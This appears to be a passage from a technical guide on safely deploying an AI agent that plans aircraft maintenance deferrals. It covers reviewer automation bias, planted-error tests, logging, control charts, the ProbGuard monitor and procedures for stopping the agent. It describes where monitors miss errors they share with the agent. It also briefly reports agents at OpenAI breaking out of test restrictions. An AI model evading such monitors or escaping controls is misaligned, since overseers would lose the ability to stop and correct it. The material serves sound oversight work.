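None of these provisions forbids software from drafting a release, and the dispatcher and captain would remain responsible for it. But a dispatcher who builds a release by hand learns about the weather by doing the work, whereas one who receives a finished draft has to make a separate effort to learn about it. If the same agent also writes the captain's briefing and leaves out a line of thunderstorms, the dispatcher and captain can both sign in good faith without knowing about the storms. The airline should therefore send the captain the original forecasts and defect log, and have the dispatcher study the weather before opening the draft.

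These rules do not cover the maintenance controller, but her airline could copy the principle that anyone who doubts a deferral can stop it.

### Experiments on people who review automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations despite contrary information. Researchers first described it in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the bias to how people allocate their attention.

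*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that indicates how large the effect can be. The 27 radiologists in the study rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the shares were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

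*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of diagnosis with a language model, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians, all registered in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

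The physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent in the other group. These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so the loss on the flawed ones was probably larger. Using the model was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *when ai steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70 percent consulted it.

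In the experiment closest to the controller's task, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and asked them to check values that an AI had extracted. Participants could accept each value or flag it as incorrect. They accepted more mistakes when correcting them took extra effort, and their prior attitude to AI was the best predictor of whether they detected errors.

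Advice can also influence people when more than one answer is reasonable. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a hiring experiment in which participants saw simulated AI recommendations, some of them racially biased, and then picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the candidates had equal credentials, so most individual choices were defensible, but taken together they followed the bias. A maintenance agent that tends to recommend deferring repairs could influence controllers in the same way.

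### How far the results carry over

The effect would probably run in the same direction in a control room, but its size would differ. In the physicians' trial, half of the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong. A controller whose agent errs once in a thousand proposals may go days without seeing an error, which makes it harder to stay alert. But she has responsibilities that people reading invented cases do not have, and she can phone someone. The answer is also easier to verify than a diagnosis, because the MEL gives the category and the time limit. That should help, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to check.

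*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found less cause for concern. It compared notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessments with notes by doctors who had not. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes, so the doctors do not seem to have copied the chatbot. But the comparison did not involve planted mistakes, so it does not show whether the doctors would have caught a serious error.

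There is little evidence from aviation. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) notes that AI for cockpits and air traffic control rooms is still in research and development, and its framework excludes generative AI. It also cites the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who argues that the more naturally an AI communicates, the less able people are to judge how far to trust it. An airline should therefore measure how well its own controllers review an agent's work.

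### Ten hours of review in one shift

Reviewing 200 proposals at three minutes each takes ten hours, which is more than one controller can do in an eight-hour shift. After handovers, phone calls and breaks, she may have six usable hours. If she spent all six on review, she would have 1.8 minutes per proposal.

Replanning by hand the ten defective proposals that the envelope checker hands back each day takes 2.5 hours. Reviewing the other 190 takes 9.5 hours, so the day's work is 12 hours, which takes two controllers with no time to spare. In a snowstorm, when the checker hands back 60 proposals, the work takes 22 hours and needs almost four controllers. Proposals also arrive unevenly, so if 60 come in during the two hours after the last evening landings, reviewing them takes three hours.

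If a routine case takes five minutes to plan by hand, an ordinary day's work would take a little over 18 hours without the agent. An agent with proper review therefore saves about a third of that time. A manager who promised the board more will be tempted to make up the difference by shortening the review.

### Comparing the remedies

The obvious remedy is to allocate review time by risk. Suppose ordinary software picks out 40 of the 200 proposals because they involve a flight restriction, an aircraft with several open defects, or an MEL entry that the model matched from free text. The controller spends six minutes on each of those and three minutes on each of 16 proposals picked at random from the other 160. The review takes 4.8 hours in total.

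The remaining 144 then take effect without review, so they must all be proposals the agent can safely handle alone, such as replacing a lamp early. At one error in a thousand, the 160 routine proposals a day would contain about 58 errors a year, and the random sample would include only six of them. The sorting also must not depend on the category the agent proposes, or a landing light wrongly deferred under category D could be sorted as routine.

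A second reviewer, whether a person or software, can catch the first one's slips, but only if the second does not know what the first decided. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence itself. Telling the judge to ignore earlier verdicts does not fully solve the problem, because that can also remove helpful corrections. If the airline uses a second model as a reviewer, withholding the first verdict until the second model has given its own is simpler.

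The controller could also decide before she sees the agent's proposal. She enters the MEL item, the repair date and any restrictions, and software then shows where the proposal differs. The trials described above did not test this arrangement, so the case for it rests on reasoning. The agent cannot influence her first answer, although she may still abandon a correct answer when she sees a confidently stated alternative.

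A less expensive safeguard is to force the controller to check the source record. The approval button stays inactive until she has opened the minimum equipment list (MEL) entry and typed in its category. A box marked "I have checked the MEL" would achieve very little, because she can tick it without checking. Given the finding by Beck and colleagues about effort, a form that demands a written reason for each rejection but none for approval will encourage approvals, so approving should take at least as much work as rejecting.

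| Remedy | Assumed time a day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review by risk | 4.8 hours instead of 10 | Most errors in routine proposals get through |
| Second review of the 40 | 4 hours more | The second reviewer may follow the first |
| Deciding first on the 40, at 10 minutes each | 2.7 hours more | Slow, and hard to keep up on a busy night |
| Forced checks on the 40, at 2 minutes each | 1.3 hours more | Covers only the records that someone chose in advance |

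Warnings about doubtful advice can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians again saw six cases, this time with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The improvement is useful, but its size is uncertain, and a green light on a wrong proposal could make the controller less careful than no light would.

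The example airline would do best to review by risk, have the controller decide first on the six daily proposals with flight restrictions, and require source checks on the other 34. Including the ten cases planned by hand, this would take just under nine hours, leaving two controllers about three hours to spare.

### Measuring review with planted errors

The most direct way to find out whether controllers catch errors is to plant wrong proposals in their queue. Software adds a wrong proposal, records the controller's decision, immediately tells her it was a test, and then shows her the genuine proposal in its place. The software must also block the planted proposal from reaching the maintenance system, and the airline should test that block thoroughly before planting proposals in live work. Controllers should know that the programme exists. Managers should see only group results, because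 controllers will learn to reject anything unusual if a test can damage their careers.

The planted errors should resemble those that get past the envelope checker and should include proposals that are too cautious as well as too lenient. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used this design, giving education experts student work with deliberately wrong scores, some too harsh and some too generous.

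Catch rates need to be measured separately for each type of error. Suppose the airline plants 45 proposals that use a neighbouring MEL entry and 45 that rely on a lamp recorded against the wrong aircraft. Controllers catch 41 of the wrong entries (91 percent) but only 11 of the lamp errors (24 percent). The overall rate of 58 percent would hide this difference. Further training would probably not help with the lamp errors, because nothing on the screen reveals them and controllers need the storeroom's records to catch them.

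A very high catch rate takes a long time to prove. The airline would need controllers to catch 98.6 percent of errors if they were the only remaining safeguard. To support that figure, they would have to catch more than 200 independent planted errors in a row, which would take over three months at two a day. The test would still somewhat overstate their catch rate, because two planted errors a day make bad proposals about ten times as common as they normally are, and people look harder for errors when they expect them.

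The time a controller spends on each decision is informative mainly when it is very short. A controller who approves a proposal with two restrictions in eight seconds has not checked it against the minimum equipment list (MEL). Taking four minutes is much weaker evidence that she did check it, since she may have been on the phone, so the software should also record which documents she opened.

A low rejection rate is ambiguous. Suppose controllers reject one proposal a day, and rightly so. Perhaps the agent makes one bad proposal a day and they catch it. But perhaps it makes four and they catch a quarter of them, in which case three a day get through. The rejection rate is 0.5 percent either way, and only the catch rate on planted errors can distinguish the two. (A change in the rejection rate can still serve as a warning signal when the airline monitors the agent.)

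### Keeping the ability to plan by hand

CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Doctors share this concern, and *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* cites a review that treats the loss of skill as a gradual, long-term risk, because relying on decision support leaves fewer opportunities to practise. These concerns are reasonable, but an airline can't use them to estimate how quickly its controllers would lose their skills.

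Controllers get some practice from the ten cases a day that the checker hands back. But these cases are unusual, and controllers deal with them one at a time, whereas an outage would leave them with the whole queue. Each controller could therefore work one shift a month by hand while the agent runs in shadow operation. The airline would also learn from these shifts how often people make inadmissible decisions without advice. Twice a year, controllers could rehearse a snowstorm in the simulator with the agent switched off.

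One shift a month is a guess, which the airline can check by giving controllers a fixed set of cases before it introduces the agent and similar cases every six months, then comparing their speed and errors. If controllers become slower or make more errors, they need more practice. Staffing matters just as much. Manual planning takes three controllers a day, so an airline that has cut its roster to two cannot fall back on it, however skilled they are.

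### Whether people should review at all

Critics of human review have a serious case when volumes are high. If one in a thousand of the agent's proposals is inadmissible and each review takes three minutes, controllers spend 50 hours to find one, even if they never miss any. Controllers can also introduce errors. If a controller changes 1 percent of the correct proposals, about two a day, and one change in ten introduces an error, she adds an error every five days, which is as many as she could remove by catching every inadmissible proposal.

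Some experimental evidence supports this view. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. On its own, the model scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians with access evidently failed to benefit from a good deal of the model's correct advice.

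One reply is that the model and the physicians in that trial worked from the same written cases, whereas a controller can learn things that aren't in any record, such as a mechanic's doubts about a repair. Another is that the one-in-a-thousand figure is only an assumption, so somebody has to keep checking. And the law still requires a dispatcher and a captain to believe that a flight is safe before they sign.

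The critics are right that human review adds little to routine proposals when the controller has three minutes and the same screen. The airline would do better to spend those hours improving the checker's rules. Despite the critics' objections, review is useful for the 40 proposals that could contribute to an accident, provided that the controller has her own sources of information and tests with planted errors show that she uses them. The airline should not count controllers' approval as a safeguard against any type of error they rarely catch.

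## Monitoring the agent in service and deciding when to stop it

A well-tested agent with careful reviewers can still become less safe in service as its conditions change. The airline may add a route, controllers may start writing shorter notes, or an older aircraft may develop unfamiliar faults. Engineers call it drift when the agent's behaviour gradually fits its conditions less well. The airline has to notice drift early, and it needs a rehearsed way to stop the agent without leaving 40 aircraft unplanned.

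### What to record for each decision

Suppose a crew lands in the dark on 29 January with no working landing light, and an investigator wants to know why the deferral did not ban night flights. The investigator needs a log made at the time, because running the agent again on the same defect may not help. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that agents can act differently even when the prompts look identical.

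| Record | Contents for the dead landing light |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The exact text the model received, including the flight programme and the time of the copy |
| Configuration | The number that identifies the model version, instructions, memory and permissions |
| Tool calls | Each request to the maintenance system, and the reply |
| Proposal | Defer, category C, repair by 5 February, no night ban |
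| Checker verdict | The result of each rule, and the version of the rules |
| Reviewer action | Who approved it, when, and which documents she opened |
| Outcome | The flights made with the defect, the mechanic's findings and any pilot report |

The investigator can use these records to narrow down the fault. If the flight programme dates from midnight, the data were stale. If the programme was current but the proposal lacked the ban, the model or its instructions were at fault, and the checker failed to catch the omission. If the proposal contained the ban but the maintenance system does not, the fault occurred after approval.

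The airline should store copies of the documents, not just links, because the manuals may change. It can also keep the model's written explanation. This is weak evidence of how the model reached its output, but software can compare it with the tool calls. If the explanation mentions a check of the MEL and the log contains no such request, a person should review the case.

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' logs can be huge and repetitive. Size is not a serious problem for this airline, because a year's log takes up only 14.6 gigabytes if each proposal comes with 100 pages of text at 2 kilobytes a page. Work is harder to trace when an agent delegates it to other agents, as it may, or uses tools that act outside the monitored system. Each delegated task therefore needs its own log entry, with the number of the task that started it.

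CISA recommends logging the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines. Otherwise, a deferral that the agent recorded under a controller's login would look like the controller's own work. Ordinary software should write the log, and the agent should have no permission to change or delete it.

### Behaviour, conditions and outcomes

The airline needs separate measures of what the agent does, what it has to work with and what happens to the aircraft.

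| Subject | Examples | When the airline finds out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's behaviour | Rejections by controllers, blocks by the checker, average time to repair | The same day, or within days |
| Its working conditions | Age of the flight programme, conflicting records, unfamiliar defects, open defects per aircraft | The same day |
| Safety outcomes | Aircraft that departed with a forbidden defect, faults that mechanics find at the repair | Days to months later |

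If controllers reject twice as many proposals as before and conditions have not changed, the agent or its configuration is probably the cause. If it has been snowing for three days, the agent may be working as well as before on harder cases. If outcomes are bad but behaviour and conditions are normal, that would mean the airline is measuring the wrong things. In the landing light case, the mistaken category D deadline would appear in the outcomes only when a mechanic or auditor compared the old defect with the MEL, perhaps in May.

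CISA gives a worked example of monitoring for a machine-learning system that reads plant data and recommends when to take equipment out of service. A statistical method flags unusual values in the predicted downtime. Dashboards, ideally built into the operators' existing screens, show the system's performance, and a log stores its timestamped inputs and outputs. Specialists regularly attack the system to find weaknesses, and the plant restricts its network connections.

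This is a good list for a system that only gives advice, but it mostly covers behaviour. If the system always predicted two days of downtime for a pump that needs five, the statistical method would not flag the predictions because none of them would be unusual. To catch this error, the plant would have to compare the predictions with the actual repairs, a check that CISA does not list in the example.

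### A control chart for rejected proposals

CISA names statistical process control as the method for finding unusual values but gives no calculation. The method's basic tool is the control chart, which plots a count over time with limits that show how far the count normally varies by chance.

Suppose that the airline's controllers review all 200 proposals a day and normally reject 5 percent, or ten, mostly for harmless reasons such as an awkward hangar slot. (To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore the proposals that the envelope checker has already blocked.) If n is the number of proposals and p the normal rejection rate, the usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the average:

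np + 3√(np(1 − p)) = 10 + 3√9.5 ≈ 19.2

The chart therefore signals on any day with 20 or more rejections. If nothing has changed, that happens by chance about once a year. If the rejection rate doubles to 10 percent, each day has a 53 percent chance of reaching 20, so the chart signals after about two days on average.

Smaller changes take longer to detect. This chart would take about eight weeks to detect a rise from 5 to 6 percent. The airline can detect such a rise sooner by keeping a running total of excess rejections. Each day, software adds the number of rejections minus 11 to the total, and resets the total to zero if it falls below zero. An alarm set at a total of 18 would give a false signal about once a year, similar to the first chart's rate, but would detect the rise to 6 percent in roughly two and a half weeks.

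A fall in rejections also matters, because it may mean that controllers have stopped reading the proposals. The daily chart is nearly useless for detecting this, since only a day with no rejections falls below its lower limit. A weekly chart has an average of 70 rejections and a lower limit of about 45. If controllers start rejecting half as many proposals, the weekly count drops to around 35 and the chart nearly always signals in the first full week.

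The total can also hide a change in the most dangerous cases. Only six proposals a day need a restriction on flying at night or in bad weather. If rejections among those six rose from 0.3 to 1.5 a day, the total would rise only from 10 to 11.2. The airline should chart these rejections separately, although with so few cases, even a monthly count would take nearly two months to show a doubling of the rejection rate from 5 to 10 percent.

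These calculations assume that rejections are independent, which they often are not. Snow can produce 15 similar rejections in one evening, and a strict controller who works every weekend will produce a weekly peak. The airline should set its limits from several months of its own counts, and widen them if the real variation is greater than the formula allows. An airline that follows a risk-based review and checks only 56 proposals a day would need about five days to detect the doubling at the same rejection rates, because it would have fewer rejections to count.

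### Why accident precursors arrive too late

An accident precursor is an event that could have led to an accident if something else had also gone wrong. An example for the airline is an aircraft that departs with a defect its MEL forbids and lands safely. Suppose the airline normally finds seven of these a year, and a new version of the agent raises that to 14.

For rare events, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average, so with an average of 7 events a year, the upper limit is 7 + 3√7 ≈ 14.9 and the chart signals at 15. If the rate doubles, a year has only a 43 percent chance of reaching 15 events, so detection takes 2.3 years on average. Counting by the month and signalling at three events reduces this to about nine months, during which the agent makes more than 50,000 proposals, but it also causes a false alarm every four years on average.

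A better chart is of limited help because the events contain little information. A year with 14 precursors is about 15 times (2¹⁴ × e⁻⁷) as probable if the precursor rate has doubled as if it has not. A day with 20 rejections is about 62 times as probable if the rejection rate has doubled. One day of rejections can thus be stronger evidence of a doubling than a year of precursors.

Rejections are only an indirect sign of danger. The rate could double because controllers have become stricter about hangar slots, or stay level while the agent makes a new error that nobody recognises. The airline should use rejections to react quickly, and use precursors to check every few months that its quick measures are still related to safety. It should also be suspicious of a year with no precursors. If the true rate were still seven a year, such a year would happen by chance less than once in a thousand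 years, so it is more likely that people have stopped reporting them.

### Predicting a violation before it happens

A control chart detects a change after it has begun. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that instead estimates from the current situation how likely the agent is to break a safety rule later. The monitor, ProbGuard, comes from the same research group as AgentSpec and works in four steps.

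**Describing the situation.** Experts define the unsafe state and choose a few yes-or-no questions relevant to it. Each combination of answers is a state. For a household robot that must not leave a hot stove unattended, the questions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long.

**Learning the transitions.** Software records many runs and counts how often each state follows another. In the stove example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off, and switched it on next in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17 percent. For states i and j, the estimated probability of moving from i to j is

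(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of times j followed i, nᵢ is the number of recorded moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of moves from i that are possible at all. Adding 1 to each count stops the monitor from treating a possible move as impossible merely because nobody has seen it yet. (In driving, where this correction would require far too much data for a formal guarantee, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues use the plain frequencies.)

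**Estimating the risk.** From the current state, the monitor calculates the probability that the agent will never reach the unsafe state.

If that probability is below a threshold, the monitor adds a warning to the model's input. With a threshold of 0.9, for instance, an estimate of 0.86 triggers the warning. An operator could instead have the monitor stop the agent or call a person.

#### What the tests found

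Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard only in simulations. The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system built from neural networks and hand-written rules, with no language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violations, though the shortest was too late to be of much use. At 0.5, it raised an alarm in 75 percent of the safe scenarios. At 0.7, the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but the monitor raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

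The household robot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model, and gave these results:

| Response to a predicted violation | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Stopping the agent at the strict threshold prevented nearly all unsafe outcomes, but also most of the useful work. Warning the model prevented more unsafe outcomes and preserved more useful work than stopping at a threshold of 0.5, which is encouraging for household chores. At an airline, the monitor should send the case to a controller rather than warn the model.

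The calculation took about 430 milliseconds per decision for the household robot. Computing the answers for all states beforehand cut the delay to less than 50 milliseconds with 32 states. In driving, the delay was about 100 milliseconds.

ProbGuard learned from only 30 runs per task or scenario. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that formally guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 at 95 percent confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs in driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household robot. The results therefore show that a small sample can produce useful warnings, but without that guarantee. Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety on such agents, but find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short periods.

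#### What it would need to work on schedules

Suppose the airline defines a state in which a repair limit is near and nobody has booked a hangar slot. Its records show that by the next day, mechanics have made 70 percent of these repairs, 20 percent are still waiting and 10 percent are overdue. If q is the chance that such a repair eventually becomes overdue, then

q = 0.1 + 0.2q

which gives q = 0.125. The chance of staying within the limit is 87.5 percent, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would alert a controller, who could book a slot. The alert might come a day or more ahead, and a delay of half a second would not matter. In these respects schedules suit the method better than driving does.

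The states are harder to get right. ProbGuard assumes that the future depends only on the current state, but a repair due tomorrow and one due in three days both count as "near", even though the first is riskier. Adding more facts to the state would separate them, but each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. Five facts about one aircraft give 32 states, and five about each of 40 aircraft give 2²⁰⁰. The airline would therefore have to model each aircraft separately, and those models could not show that two aircraft need the same technician tonight.

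Good data would also be scarce, because an airline with seven precursors a year has few examples of the moves that matter most. It could generate more in a simulator, but the estimates would then not account for anything the simulator leaves out. The monitor does not learn while it runs, so each new model version, and perhaps each new season, would require new data.

The question of whether a violation will occur must also cover a fixed period, because aircraft maintenance, unlike a robot's cooking task, never finishes. If the risk of a violation is a constant 1 percent each week, the chance of getting through a year without one is 59 percent, and over a long enough period it approaches zero, so any threshold would eventually trigger an alarm. The airline should instead ask about the next ten days, or the time until the next repair limit.

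ProbGuard is worth trying on schedules as an extra source of alerts. The airline should not count ProbGuard as a safeguard until it has compared the alerts with several months of real repairs.

### False alarms and shared blind spots

An airline with ten control charts, each giving one false alarm a year, should expect ten false alarms a year. If the agent goes wrong twice a year and the charts catch it both times, ten of the twelve alarms are false. CISA advises operators to make this comparison, and warns that alarm errors distract staff and can cause unnecessary downtime or even safety incidents.

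After a few false alarms, it is usually better to make the response less disruptive than to raise the limits. Reading 20 rejected proposals at three minutes each takes an hour. The airline can manage that ten times a year, but not ten fleet-wide stops. Controllers who expected a fleet-wide stop after every alarm would also learn to avoid triggering the alarm.

A monitor that raises no alarm is more dangerous when it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent makes 73 inadmissible proposals a year and an independent monitor misses one in ten, or about seven. A monitor that uses the same language model and misreads the same MEL entries might miss 60. The figure of 60 is illustrative, because nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often such a monitor repeats the agent's errors.

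The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using several independent monitoring systems to check the agent's reports against system logs. It also suggests having redundant agents validate one another's outputs. Redundant agents help only to the extent that their models and data differ.

Even simple monitoring software can miss a fault in data it shares with the agent. Suppose a fault makes the copying program stamp the midnight flight programme with the current time. The agent uses it, the checker accepts it as fresh and the dashboard shows normal conditions. The controller sees the same copy and rejects nothing, so the control chart also looks normal. To find a fault like this, someone has to compare the records with actual conditions. A mechanic could take ten open deferrals a week and inspect the aircraft, which makes 520 checks a year. If 1 percent of the records were wrong, she would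 find about five errors.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

CISA recommends that operators set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. The airline should do this before the agent enters service, because on a busy night there will always be an argument for waiting one more hour. It might use these triggers:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| An inadmissible proposal reaches an aircraft | Stop all the agent's deferrals |
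| The log shows an action that nobody approved | Stop the agent completely and treat it as a security incident |
| The model version changes without the airline's approval | Stop the agent completely |
| Controllers reject 20 or more proposals in a day | Restrict the agent to advice until someone has read them |
| The average time to repair stays above 4.5 days for two weeks | Investigate within a week, and stop deferrals if nobody can explain it |

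Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations to decide before deployment who monitors an agent, who reviews incidents and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. At the airline, any controller on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking a manager. Software should also stop it automatically for any trigger a program can detect, such as an unapproved version. Restarting should require the safety manager's consent, because a mistaken restart could contribute to an accident, which is worse than the money lost to an unnecessary stop.

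### What a stop has to reach

A stop button that only closes the agent's window on the controller's screen may leave work running elsewhere. The airline's procedure could have six steps:

1. Revoke the agent's access to the maintenance system.
2. Cut the connection between the agent's software and the model.
3. Cancel proposals that await approval, scheduled jobs and any tasks delegated to other agents.
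4. List the instructions that have already gone to other systems, and find out which can still be cancelled.
5. Recheck the open deferrals, starting with the aircraft that will soonest make a flight on which the defect matters.
6. Hand new defects to controllers, and inform the pilots and the office that assigns aircraft to flights.

Revoking the agent's access to its tools comes first because the agent can do nothing to an aircraft without them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* likewise argues that an order to stop is worth little if the AI can still use its tools. The access and every delegated task should also expire automatically at the end of each shift, so that a task the airline forgets about lasts hours rather than months.

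OpenAI has built a central stop for its own research jobs, after agents under test broke out of their restrictions earlier in 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds* reports that the software running a model checks with a central service before fulfilling each request, and the service blocks the request if someone has stopped the job. OpenAI says a job halts within 35 seconds of the order. If OpenAI's figure is right, that would be quick enough for an airline whose agent makes a proposal every seven minutes. However, the halt prevents only further output from the model.

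Stopping the agent may not stop instructions it has already sent. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of a payment order that may still go through after the business has stopped the agent. At the airline, an approved proposal may already have reserved a lamp and a hangar slot. Those reservations are harmless, but the deferrals are not, because each one continues to allow an aircraft to fly with a defect unrepaired. Staff can use the configuration number on each proposal to find all the deferrals that a faulty version produced. If the cause is unknown, they should recheck all 80 deferrals.

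A defect that nobody has dealt with yet is less urgent for safety, because the aircraft stays on the ground until someone decides what to do about it.

#### Rehearsing the stop

In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill for network operators that an airline could copy. Staff give a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a pending message and a queued update, and withdraw its permission halfway through. They do not accept a green light on a dashboard as evidence, so they check independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials failed, the delegated tasks ended and the log recorded it all.

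Homeland Security Newswire adds that operators should run such a drill with agents working together, because separate tests can miss what the agents do as a group. Testing them together matters more for a grid operator with several cooperating agents than for the airline, whose agent has two functions and no permission to delegate. Both articles are opinion pieces unsupported by trial results, but the drill costs little and can expose an obvious fault in an afternoon.

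### How long people can carry the load

Planning an ordinary day's defects by hand takes a little over 18 hours, which is about three controllers' work at six usable hours each. Suppose the airline rosters only two. On the day the agent is stopped, they have 12 usable hours between them, and about 75 routine defects are still unplanned at midnight. Rechecking 80 deferrals at three minutes each adds four hours of work, so the first day needs almost four controllers.

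A third controller on call solves most of this, but the airline has to know how long she would be available. After a serious fault, engineers may want 3,000 new cases in shadow operation before they trust the agent again, which takes 15 days at 200 cases a day. If overtime rules and leave allow a third controller for only seven days, managers will be under pressure to restart the agent about a week early. Alternatively, the airline can fly less. Two controllers can plan for roughly 26 of the 40 aircraft, and the airline can decide beforehand which 14 to park.

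Bad weather greatly increases the manual workload. A snowy day with 60 difficult defects at 15 minutes each and 140 routine ones at five takes nearly 27 hours of work by hand. An airline that can find only three controllers at short notice should reduce its flying when a blizzard is forecast, rather than wait to see how the agent performs.

Other industries have had to use their fallbacks. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* describes how hackers took over a controller at a water pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023. The operators disconnected it and ran the station by hand. People can manage one station that serves two townships, but a utility that had handed an agent the scheduling of every station would need many more people who still remembered how to do the work.

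### Conditions for restarting

If an alarm turns out to be false, the agent can return the same day, once a controller has read the rejected proposals and written down why they were harmless. After a real fault, the airline should restart only when:

- it has found the cause, or the checker now blocks that type of error
- staff have rechecked every deferral that the fault could have affected
- the agent passes the fixed set of dangerous cases and a new set that resembles the failure
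- shadow operation has produced enough clean cases for the authority the agent will have
- the safety manager, who does not answer for delays, has agreed in writing.

Engineers can meet the first condition without knowing why the model chose wrongly, by taking that choice away from it. For example, pilots could select the component from a list. Merely adding "be careful with landing lights" to the instructions does not meet the condition, even if the next 50 cases are correct.

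The agent should return to service in stages, like a new version, but starting with advice only. The control charts need new limits if the repair changed how often controllers reject proposals. If the same trigger occurs again within a few months, the airline's explanation of the first failure was probably wrong, and the airline should withdraw that task from the agent and repeat the hazard analysis.

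## Writing the assurance case

The airline now has a hazard analysis, test results, catch rates for its controllers and a rehearsed way to stop the agent. It still has to explain why together they show the agent is safe enough to use. It does this in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Most engineers call it a safety case when it deals only with safety.

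British nuclear plants adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, and offshore oil, railways and high-rise housing followed after their own disasters. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the reasoning was that a regulator can set the goals, but the people who build and run a system know best how to meet them. This matters most where technology changes faster than detailed rules can, as it does with agents.

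### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the envelope checker blocks every deferral that lacks a required night ban". The evidence might be a test on 500 deferrals from which engineers had deleted the ban. The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. Here, the argument would be that the checker takes each restriction from the MEL itself and that the 500 deferrals cover every MEL entry with a night ban.

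People writing assurance cases tend to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published framework for placing evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Readers then have to guess why the test results should establish that claim.

An assumption is a claim the argument relies on without proving, for instance that the MEL in the software matches the one the authority approved. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail even though the evidence is genuine. For example, the checker may look up only the entry cited in the proposal, and the model may have cited the wrong one. The airline can answer a defeater with more evidence, narrow the claim, or leave the defeater in the case and explain why it accepts the risk.

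Engineers usually draw an assurance case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. For an airline with 40 aircraft, a table and a page of text are enough.

### What fits a model the operator cannot inspect

The University of York has published two widely used methods. One, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), covers a single machine-learning component in six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. It deals mainly with models that engineers train on labelled examples and then freeze. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to automatic braking for pedestrians and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of evidence. Some of these describe the training data and the developers' choices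 in building the model. An airline that rents a language model does not have these records, and its supplier is unlikely to provide them.

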